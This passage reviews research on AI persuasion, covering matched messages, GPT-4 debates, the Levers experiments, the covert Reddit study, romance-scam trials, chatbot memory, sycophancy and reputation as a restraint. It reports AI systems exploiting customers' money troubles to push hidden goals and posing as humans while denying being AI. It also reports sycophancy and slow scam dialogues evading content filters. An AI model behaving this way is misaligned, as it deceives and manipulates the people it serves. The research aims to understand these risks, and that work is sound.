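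### Early experiments on matched messages

The first tests with large language models produced conflicting results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran four studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile influenced people significantly more than unmatched ones. The studies measured influence partly by how persuasive people found the messages and how much they were willing to pay or donate.

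Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, began with ten real political adverts from Facebook. They scored each advert for how well it should appeal to people high in openness, and calculated how far it was from each reader's own openness:

mismatch = | reader's openness − advert's openness |

Both scores are in standard deviations from the average. If a reader is one standard deviation above average and the advert is half a standard deviation below, the mismatch is 1.5. The closeness of the match helped predict how persuasive people rated the adverts, even after accounting for the reader's openness and the advert's score. When ChatGPT rewrote adverts to suit a trait, people found the tailored versions slightly more persuasive.

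Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and asked it to persuade them on political issues. GPT-4 was persuasive, but the details made no significant difference, according to a summary in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024).

These findings may conflict because Simchon and colleagues measured how persuasive a message seemed, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured its effect on opinions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to physiological signals, treats these as separate outcomes. It cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's style affected trust and empathy in conversations about charity, but had no consistent effect on donations. The difference in measures can't explain everything Matz and colleagues found, since some of their outcomes involved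 money.

### GPT-4 in debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that people cite most often for the power of personalisation. In it, 900 people in the United States took part in 600 debates. Each participant first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The platform then paired them with GPT-4 or another participant, and randomly assigned a proposition (such as whether students should wear uniforms) and a side to argue. Some opponents, both human and AI, could see the participant's personal information. GPT-4 was instructed to use it "astutely" to choose its arguments.

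Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, debated it for ten minutes and rated it again. Their opponent was either a human or an AI, and either had personal information about them or did not. The topics were also divided into three levels by how strongly people tend to feel about them, which made 12 conditions with 50 debates in each. The results compare the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with each kind of opponent to the odds for a human opponent who had no personal information.

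| Opponent | Change in odds | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The article concluded that GPT-4 gained from the six facts and humans did not. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in the comparison between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The odds were 48.7 per cent higher with the facts (1.812 ÷ 1.219 is about 1.49), with a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. The p-value is 0.07, not 0.04 as first published, so the difference is not statistically significant. The corrected article acknowledges that this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation helped GPT-4.

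Salvi and colleagues still maintain that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. This claim compares how much the information helped GPT-4 with how much it helped humans, and both estimates are uncertain. The interval for humans who had the information includes a modest benefit, and they had to read and use it under a time limit.

The 81 per cent is relative to a human baseline that was slightly worse than no persuasion at all, because participants in every condition except personalised GPT-4 tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side they had been told to argue. Throughput seems to explain much of AI's lead over champion debaters, but it can't explain GPT-4's success here. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than the humans did.

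### What the 64 per cent means

News coverage usually reported a different figure from the same experiment. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* states that models with personal information were more persuasive than humans 64 per cent of the time. This figure excludes cases where the AI and the human were equally persuasive, and it follows from the odds. If the odds are 1.81 times as high, the AI is more persuasive in 1.81 ÷ (1.81 + 1), or 64 per cent, of the remaining comparisons.

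An invented example shows how much the ties matter. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 20 per cent of people agree with a proposition after debating a human, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 1.81 gives odds of 0.45, so about 31 per cent agree after debating personalised GPT-4. Now pick one person at random from each group and compare them:

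- in 25 per cent of pairs, only the person who debated GPT-4 agrees
- in 14 per cent of pairs, only the person who debated the human agrees
- in 61 per cent of pairs, both agree or neither does

Out of every hundred pairs, 39 have a winner, and GPT-4 wins 25 of those, or 64 per cent. That figure is not the share of people it persuaded. Only 31 per cent of the people who debated it agree with the proposition afterwards, and some of them agreed before they started.

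Researchers have also misread the 81 per cent, which compares personalised GPT-4 with humans who had no personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives it as the advantage of a persuader with personal data over one without, and cites it as part of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. The figure that compares GPT-4 with and without personal data is the 48.7 per cent, which might be due to chance.

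### The Levers experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a much clearer answer, based on a sample about 85 times as large. In its experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. (Hackenburg also led the comparison with champion debaters.) The experiments compared personalised models with similar models that had no profile of the person, so the measured effect of personalisation doesn't depend on how well humans argue.

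The team tried three methods of personalisation. The first added the participant's starting attitude, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second trained the model on earlier conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts. The third used the same data to train a separate model, which chose the most persuasive of several draft replies. Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5, an increase of about 5 per cent. No method added more than one point in any of the studies.

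Other changes had much larger effects. Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of general text, increased persuasion by up to 51 per cent. The most useful method was a reward model, which predicted how far each reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn the system wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised a small Llama model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive, increased persuasion by 27 per cent, from 8.3 points to 10.6.

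These gains came with a loss of accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims may not have caused the gains, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

The result is strong evidence that simple profiles add little to political persuasion, but it is not evidence against live adjustment. The reward model based its predictions on the conversation so far, so it could favour replies that suited the particular person. Some of the gain from post-training may come from adjusting better to each person. Some may also come from making more checkable claims, since the open models made about one more per conversation with the reward model. In the same experiments,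 talking to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Live adjustment probably contributed to this difference, but people in conversations also saw more text and spent more time on the issue.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Participants in those studies knew they were taking part in research. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post opinions for others to challenge and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they posted 1,783 comments.

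The researchers described their method and results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The researchers had trained the third version on replies that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, and a judge model chose between them in a knockout tournament.

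The personalised replies earned a delta 18.0 per cent of the time, the generic ones 16.8 per cent and those from the specially trained version 9.0 per cent. Human replies to posts on the forum succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time, and the headline claim was that AI did three to six times as well as people. But the results provide almost no evidence that personalisation helped. There were 478 usable posts, or about 160 for each version if the groups were equal in size, so the personalised replies earned about two more deltas than the generic ones.

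The comparison with humans has problems too. The AI posted the best of its 16 drafts, while the ordinary human replies included careless ones. The researchers also discarded posts that had since been deleted, more than half of the total, and the remaining posts may not be typical. In some replies, the bots lied about who they were. According to 404 Media's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, they posed as a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Users may have awarded some deltas for these invented experiences rather than for the arguments.

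Critics objected mainly that the people on the forum had not consented. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The researchers replied that their findings would help people understand and resist AI manipulation. They then decided not to publish, so other scientists can judge the experiment only from its abstract.

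### Donation appeals and adverts

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) directly tested whether knowing the person makes an AI more persuasive, and also measured what happens when the profile is wrong. Participants saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

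Caffier and colleagues compared fundraising posts written by GPT-4.5 and by humans. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were falsely personalised to suit someone very different. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. False personalisation reduced donations in the first study, with 658 people, and accurate personalisation increased them in the second, with 642. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than the human ones in both. The human writers were not professional fundraisers and the stake was only ten cents, but the first study's result suggests that a system that personalises its messages wrongly can be less persuasive than one that doesn't personalise them.

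Adverts provide less direct evidence. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked 400 people to compare adverts by AI and by human experts, both tailored to readers high in openness or neuroticism. People chose the two about equally often, with the AI's adverts getting 51.1 per cent of choices. In a second study with 800 people, the adverts used general principles such as authority and scarcity, and the AI's share rose to 59.1 per cent. This suggests that AI's advantage over human advertisers comes from writing well for everyone, not from tailoring, although the second study also introduced images and neither study compared tailored and untailored adverts by the same writer.

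### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different baselines. The 81 per cent figure compares personalised AI with humans who had no profile of the person, while the 0.43-point figure compares it with AI that had no profile. The experiments agree better when the baseline is always a message or conversation produced without the profile.

| Experiment | What the AI knew | Gain from the profile |
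|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Significant |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six demographic facts | Odds 48.7% higher, not significant |
| Levers experiments | Starting attitude and reasons; up to nine further facts | 0.43 points on top of 8.5 |
| Zurich experiment | Five facts inferred from past posts | 1.2 points in success rate, well within chance |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Found in one of two studies |

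The interval in the corrected debate experiment is wide enough to include a gain as small as the one in the Levers experiments. The debate experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 benefited greatly from a profile, so the difference between the two studies' results doesn't need an explanation.

The AIs that weren't given a profile may also have had much of the information a profile would provide. On r/ChangeMyView, people explain at length what they believe and why, and the generic AI read all of it. In the Levers experiments, any model could learn someone's reasons by asking. A persuader who already knows why someone opposes a higher pension age may gain little from learning that she is 62.

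Message length could also affect how much knowing the listener helps. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at a time in the debates, so choosing the right argument for the listener may have mattered more. A model that makes dozens of claims in 15 minutes is likely to include one that suits the listener even without tailoring. This is speculative, and the other experiments show no clear pattern by message length.

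Thin profiles are the other likely explanation. A profile helps only if different people respond best to different messages, which Salvi and colleagues note that earlier research on microtargeting has disputed. Imagine an audience that is half worriers and half risk-takers. A message about safety moves worriers by 10 points and risk-takers by 6, and a message about growth does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves them by 8 points on average. If the system identifies the right type with probability *a*, and sends the matching message, then:

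average effect = 10*a* + 6(1 − *a*)

Perfect identification gives 10 points, 85 per cent accuracy gives 9.4, and random guessing gives 8, the same as having no profile. A profile less accurate than random guessing makes the message less persuasive than having no profile, as with the falsely personalised donation posts. If trait scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 puts people in the correct half about 58 per cent of the time, which would add only a third of a point over random guessing. A perfect profile would add nothing if worriers and risk-takers both responded best to the message about safety.

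Opinions on policy may be close to that last case. The arguments about the pension age are public, and a good one probably works on many kinds of people. But the teacher's decision about her savings could depend on something private that her age and politics don't reveal, such as a recent bereavement or a promise to help her grandson buy a flat. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects on behaviour, and argues that vulnerability depends on context and is not necessarily a fixed trait. If so, a chatbot that notices she is upset tonight may have a greater advantage than one that has her personality scores.

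Profiles also help a fraudster choose his victims. Even if knowing about the teacher didn't make his chatbot more persuasive, he could learn from her forum posts that she has a lump sum and nobody at home to ask for advice. Experiments that assign participants at random can't detect this advantage, because the persuader doesn't choose whom to talk to.

### Using a weakness against someone

Many models will exploit a person's weakness if doing so serves their instructions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. They first recorded which of two options a model recommended by itself, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one case, a customer who was very short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all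 20 times before it was told to promote the voucher. After that, it cited her shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher.

To check that the models were responding to the weakness, Jiang and colleagues compared each message with a near-identical one in which the customer said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. They counted the replies that used the customer's situation to push the hidden goal. Across nine open models, the goal increased such replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not, and by 6.7 points more for customers in distress than for those who were not. There was no such effect for customers who had nobody to talk to, and the models exploited customers who claimed to know a lot slightly more than those who admitted to knowing little.

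Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble in this way, but GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies, so a capable model need not behave like this. Jiang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models trained on people's approval learned to target the users easiest to manipulate, so a deployer does not always have to ask for this behaviour.

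No real customers took part, so the experiment shows what models will write but not whether it works. The two can differ, as they did when Google DeepMind told a chatbot to use manipulative cues. A message that mentions someone's money troubles could make her feel understood or suspicious.

Research on detailed profiles has the opposite limitation, because the participants are real but the chatbot has no hostile aim. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot was not trying to change their minds or get anything from them. For one group, it received a summary of a long survey about the person's psychology, life events and circumstances, and for another, it drew its profile from memory of earlier conversations. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated contact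 than on personalisation, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

The missing experiment would give the same persuader a detailed profile of some people but not others, and have it try to manipulate all of them about something they care about. Researchers can't ethically do that to lonely or indebted people with real money at stake. A fair comparison with human manipulators would also need skilled fraudsters with the same information. The humans in the debate experiment were ordinary participants who had six facts and ten minutes, while a fraudster who befriends the teacher may have months to learn what she fears.

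## What tirelessness and memory add over weeks of contact

Tirelessness and memory, two of the advantages claimed for an adversarial AI, should matter most when contact lasts for weeks. In a week-long experiment modelled on romance scams, people trusted an AI more than a human operator and did what it asked more often. But only 22 people took part, and larger trials suggest that memory alone does little to change how people feel about a chatbot.

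### What it means not to tire

A tireless persuader answers at any hour, and its hundredth message is as careful as its first. Insults and repeated questions do not irritate it, and it loses nothing by waiting for the right moment. The fraudster, by contrast, is asleep when the teacher lies awake worrying, and his replies get careless late in the evening. He may snap at her when she asks about the fees for the fifth time, and waiting months for her to decide takes time he could spend on someone else.

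An AI's replies can still get worse over a long exchange. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so after many days it may lose track of what the person told it.

Within one session, tirelessness doesn't seem to matter much. The human persuaders studied by Hackenburg and colleagues showed no fatigue, and the AI's lead did not come from keeping people talking. When the AI was slowed down, its conversations lasted about as many turns, but it lost its lead. Over weeks, the effort of waiting probably matters most, because it determines which people a manipulator thinks are worth pursuing.

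### How scam gangs spend their time

In a romance-baiting scam, fraudsters befriend or romance someone online, then steer them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in South-East Asia where gangs run these scams, along with five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, and most of those were human trafficking survivors. The workers contact strangers, win their trust over weeks or months and then pass them to senior staff, who take the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent worked on making contact and building trust.

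Because this work takes so long, the gangs are selective about whom they pursue. In the first few conversations, workers find out a person's job, family background, daily schedule and investing experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts. The limits on workers' time therefore give sceptical people some protection, which an AI system that loses nothing by waiting would weaken.

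One victim's account shows how patience can work on a cautious person. The victim had long refused an online partner's investment advice because it seemed risky. The partner praised this caution and apologised for any discomfort, then asked the victim to help manage his own account instead. He then began to talk about moving to the same city and building a life together.

Gangs already use AI, but mainly to help their workers. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Some gangs were testing ways for one worker to run several chats at once. None of the insiders described an AI handling the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. This cost advantage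 may not last, since the price of using models has been falling.

### An AI and a human over seven days

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build trust by itself. The 22 people who completed the experiment spent at least 15 minutes a day for seven days chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners. They believed both were human. One was a person recruited from a university and given six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both had similar personas and followed seven-day plans based on scammers' playbooks. The AI's plan included a "sick day" on the fourth day to gain sympathy. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

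To pass as human, the AI had to give up some of its usual advantages. It wrote messages of 10 to 30 words, added small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline overnight unless the participant wrote first. If a participant stopped replying, another model judged whether they seemed open to more conversation before the AI sent a friendly message. Long replies full of facts, which seem to explain much of AI's success in political conversations, can't explain its success here.

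Participants gave the AI significantly higher overall trust scores than the human (p = 0.007; a gap this large would be rare if they trusted both equally). The difference was clear for emotional trust and felt connection, but not for reliability. Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, and one described its company as "almost addictive". 46 per cent complied with the AI's request about the app, compared with 18 per cent for the human's.

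Among 22 people, those percentages come to about ten and four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but that result is fragile. If the counts were ten and four, a standard exact test for paired answers would find a significant difference only if all four people who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The apps also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app that it had mentioned two days earlier as a project it was helping a friend with, while the human recommended a puzzle app on another pretext. Some participants may have preferred one of the apps.

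The human partners were also much less practised than real scammers, who may have months of experience and face violence if they miss their quotas. Participants had agreed to talk to both partners every day, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI could hold the attention of someone free to ignore it. It also doesn't isolate the effect of tirelessness, because the AI was warm and attentive and had a memory, and nobody varied these features separately. The result for trust is still notable because the AI had to hide its speed and keep up a false identity for a week.

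Slow contact may also be harder for automated filters to detect. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues and ran them through three content filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6 per cent of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2 per cent of the romance dialogues, and it flagged those for innocent remarks. The filters checked one message at a time, and in the weeks before anyone mentions money, each message is friendly conversation.

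### What a chatbot remembers

A language model does not by itself retain a conversation once it ends. Persistent memory is a separate system that saves text about the person and adds some of it to the model's instructions in later conversations.

The saved text is often a summary written by another model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation and then combined the daily summaries into weekly ones. The summaries covered facts about the person, their preferences and emotions, the chatbot's advice, and any claims it had made about itself. The agent in the romance-scam experiment received a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages in full. Other systems save short separate statements, such as "user is retired", and search for those that seem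 relevant to the current message.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites tests in which AI systems had difficulty finding relevant information, reasoning across several conversations and keeping up with changes in what a person wanted. But an assistant may also have information that the person never gave it, because some can draw on data from other apps, as Akbulut and colleagues note.

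People usually have less control over a chatbot's memory than its deployer does. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of AI companions said that some apps let them remove particular conversations from memory, and that they used this to shape what the companion "knew" about them. One was sure the provider kept a copy anyway. *ZifaMem* (2026), which presents a memory system for companions, recommends letting people inspect, correct and delete what it has stored. An adversarial deployer has no reason to offer these controls, and could have the chatbot keep notes that the person never sees.

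### How memory could help an adversary

The most obvious use of memory is to bring up what someone has disclosed. If the teacher mentions in March that she is afraid of being a burden to her son, the chatbot can mention that fear in May, when she hesitates over the fund. There is some evidence that memory also encourages people to disclose more. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* cites earlier research on CareCall, a system for public health check-ins, whose long-term memory supported a sense of familiarity and greater disclosure about health. According to *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), people who felt that an AI remembered them tended to disclose more in the next session. This is a correlation, and people who were already opening up may have been more inclined to feel remembered. The systems in these studies did not use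 what they learned against anyone.

A chatbot could also keep track of what has worked, as in the "persuasion profiles" that Rosenberg predicted. It might record that the teacher ignores charts but responds to stories about other retired people. None of the trials described here tested this. Summaries like the ones Kirk's team used were meant to record facts, feelings and advice, though they could incidentally include which arguments had succeeded.

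Finally, memory could help a chatbot keep a false persona consistent. If it claims to have a sister in Leeds, it must still remember her a month later. Gressel and colleagues come closest to testing this, and in their study the persona survived serious lapses. The AI forgot one participant's name and introduced itself again by accident, but participants accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". When the team asked three models with this persona whether they were AIs, using five differently worded questions 20 times each, the models denied it every time. That shows a model will keep up the lie when challenged, but not that it can keep a story consistent for months.

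*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* describes a participant who began to see an AI as a mere tool after a memory lapse. People might have forgiven a human for the same mistake. If so, good memory matters more for an openly artificial companion than for a fraudster's chatbot that poses as a person and can blame a lapse on tiredness.

### Trials of attachment and dependence

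Larger trials have followed people who used chatbots for days or weeks, mostly to see whether they became attached. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less at the end of the study, even after adjustment for their levels at the start.

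The participants chose how long to talk, however, so becoming lonelier may have led them to use the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they could not measure the average effect of four weeks of use. People randomly assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but less dependent on the chatbot.

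Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how the chatbot behaved. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults had short conversations each weekday with a version of Llama 3.1. The team adjusted the model's internal activations to make it warmer or colder by degrees. The warm versions expressed emotion, claimed human experiences and showed interest in the relationship, while the cold ones were formal and impersonal.

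On 100-point scales, people who had the warm versions felt 10.3 points better understood than people who had the cold ones, and were 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. For 23 per cent of participants, sadness at parting grew over the month while enjoyment declined. The team estimated that one extra person would follow this pattern for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

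People may keep coming back to a chatbot they enjoy less and less, which matters for the claim that an AI can stay as long as the person allows. But the warmest version created less attachment than a moderately warm one, so an adversary can't keep increasing attachment by being more affectionate.

The same trial randomly assigned whether the chatbot had a memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it. Memory made them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3.0 points, but it didn't make the conversations more engaging, likeable or helpful, or affect loneliness or emotional health. Even without a memory, warm chatbots scored 13.2 points higher than cold ones on seeming to remember. A chatbot may therefore seem to remember people partly because it is friendly.

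The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues supports the same conclusion, as repeated contact mattered more than personalisation. In a two-day pilot, the team noticed the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations and changed its instructions to prevent this. An adversarial deployer might instruct the model to escalate instead, so trials with such safeguards may understate how attached people could become.

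| Trial | Length | People | Varied memory? | Tried to get something from people? | Human comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | 7 days | 22 | No | Yes, to install an app | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 992 | Yes | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 | No | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 | Yes | In separate tasks, not reported with the main results | No |

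A person can be attached to a chatbot without being manipulated by it. Someone who would be sad to lose one might do as it asks to keep it, or might enjoy its company and ignore its advice about money. The romance-scam experiment measured both trust and compliance, and the AI did better on both, but with so few participants it is hard to tell whether one led to the other.

### Whether repeated persuasion adds up

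Repeated contact would also let a persuader renew an effect before it fades, as the argument's fifth premise suggests. If each conversation shifts someone's attitude by *e* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift remains when the next conversation starts, then after many conversations:

total effect = *e* ÷ (1 − *r*)

In the Levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If every conversation added 10 points on a 100-point scale (an invented figure), monthly conversations would build up to 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 points. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 80 per cent remains after a week, so weekly conversations would build up to 50 points. Daily conversations would build up to more than 300, which is impossible. Later conversations must therefore add less than the first, and how much less determines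 whether weeks of contact are far more dangerous than one evening.

Few published results bear on this. Kirk and colleagues included weekly tasks in which participants talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas or about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results could show whether persuasion builds up and whether memory helps, but the team reserved them for a separate paper. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides a dataset of persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults over four waves, including how persuaded they were each time. Researchers could use it to see how the effect changes with repeated conversations, but not to compare an AI with a human.

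### When memory makes a chatbot agree too much

Memory can also make a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with people at the expense of accuracy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems with five model families, using artificial conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. Models with a memory system were up to 40 per cent more sycophantic than models given the earlier conversation itself.

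The main cause seems to be what the system saves. Suppose the teacher says that the government guarantees her fund, and an honest assistant explains that it doesn't. A memory system that saves only short extracts from what she said may record her belief without the correction. A week later, the assistant may treat the guarantee as fact.

*PersistBench* (2026) found that models repeated strong opinions stored in memory even when the current question was factual and didn't ask for the user's view. They also flattered people's self-image and deferred to their claimed expertise. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for another kind of sycophancy, in which a model confirms a memory it doesn't have. If the teacher says, "I told you last week that my bank had approved this fund," the assistant might agree that she did.

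These tests measure what models write, not how it affects people. Sycophancy would also sometimes hinder a manipulator, since a chatbot that defers to the teacher's doubts won't sell her the fund. It would help an adversary more during trust-building, when the aim is to be agreeable, or when the victim already holds a mistaken belief that favours the fraud. In checks before their trial, Kirk's team found that making the model warmer also made it much more sycophantic, so warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate in practice.

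### Partners, cult leaders and gangs

An abusive partner or a cult leader may know far more about someone than a chatbot does. He has watched her with her family and seen what frightens her. He can also hold her bank cards, listen to her phone calls and make her choose between him and her friends. A chatbot can't do any of this through conversation alone. The teacher can close the app and ring her son, whereas someone who leaves an abusive partner or a closed community may lose her home as well. An assistant that managed her email and payments would have more power over her, but only because someone had given it access.

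The trials also involved much less contact than an intimate relationship. Participants in the study by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks. Barnes's argument was about a companion that spent hours a week with its user, so four weeks of brief daily chats can neither confirm nor refute it.

Scam gangs keep notes and follow scripts, like any organised manipulator, and use stand-ins or face-swapping software for the occasional video call. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers, so the persona does not depend on any one worker. Gangs leave the final stage to their most experienced staff because it requires improvising and sensing when a victim is about to resist. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling that stage even if AI takes over the earlier ones.

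A gang that automated those earlier stages would have less need for a compound that the police can raid. A fraudster working alone would gain more, because he could keep many relationships going for months without the staff, shifts and files this now requires.

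## What restrains a human liar and may not restrain an AI

The argument's seventh premise is that concern for their reputation keeps many people from manipulating others but does not restrain an AI. This is true when nobody can trace who deployed the AI, but much less true of a chatbot that carries a company's name. Experiments on cheating suggest that another difference may matter more. People often refuse instructions to cheat, while language models have usually followed them.

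### When a lie pays

A simple model shows how reputation restrains a liar. Anyone who finds out about the lie may stop dealing with him, so he has to weigh what he gains now against what he may lose later. The lie pays when:

gain from the lie > chance of exposure × value of the future dealings lost

Suppose a financial adviser earns £100 a year from the retired teacher. He cares less about money he has to wait for, so he multiplies each year's income by 0.9 for every year until it arrives. If she would otherwise stay with him indefinitely, her custom is worth:

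£100 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = £100 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = £900

If there is a 30 per cent chance that she finds out, lying to her costs him 0.3 × £900, or £270, on average. Lies worth less than £270 do not pay. An adviser who plans to leave town soon might use a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Her custom would then be worth only £100 to him, and any lie worth more than £30 would pay.

The risk of losing the client's business would not by itself stop the adviser from stealing her £40,000 savings, because it costs him only £270 on average. The risk that other people may hear about the theft protects her. If he has 200 clients like her and all of them would leave, he stands to lose £180,000. A 30 per cent chance of that loss costs him £54,000 on average, which is more than he could steal from her.

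A fraudster using a false name has no such clients. If someone exposes him, he loses at most what it costs to build another identity. When a new profile costs £5, a 30 per cent chance of exposure costs him £1.50 on average. Trust is usually the most expensive part to replace, because a person may need weeks of conversation to rebuild it. An AI can do that work cheaply, so even a fraudster who was already hiding loses less when he is exposed.

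A speaker can also borrow trust from other people and institutions. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) describes how public claims rest on chains of testimony and institutional certification, which speakers can exploit for gain. A chatbot with no history of its own could cite a financial regulator's register, truthfully or not. If the lie is discovered, some of the damage falls on the regulator.

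### Shame, sympathy and accomplices

The model leaves out much of what keeps ordinary people honest. They may be ashamed to lie, feel sorry for the victim or fear prison. A fraud that needs several people is riskier, because any of them may refuse to take part or may tell others about it afterwards. Gressel and colleagues could describe the scam compounds in such detail because insiders talked to them.

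Training can make a language model refuse some requests, which partly replaces the restraint that shame puts on a person. But the threat of prison does not deter a model, and a model will not fall out with its operator and go to the police, as a human liar might.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what happens to some of these restraints when people hand a task to a machine. In the first main experiment, 597 people each saw ten die rolls in private. They earned one cent for each one reported, two cents for each two and so on, so they could make more money by lying. The team randomly assigned them to one of four ways of reporting. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a machine do it.

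| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

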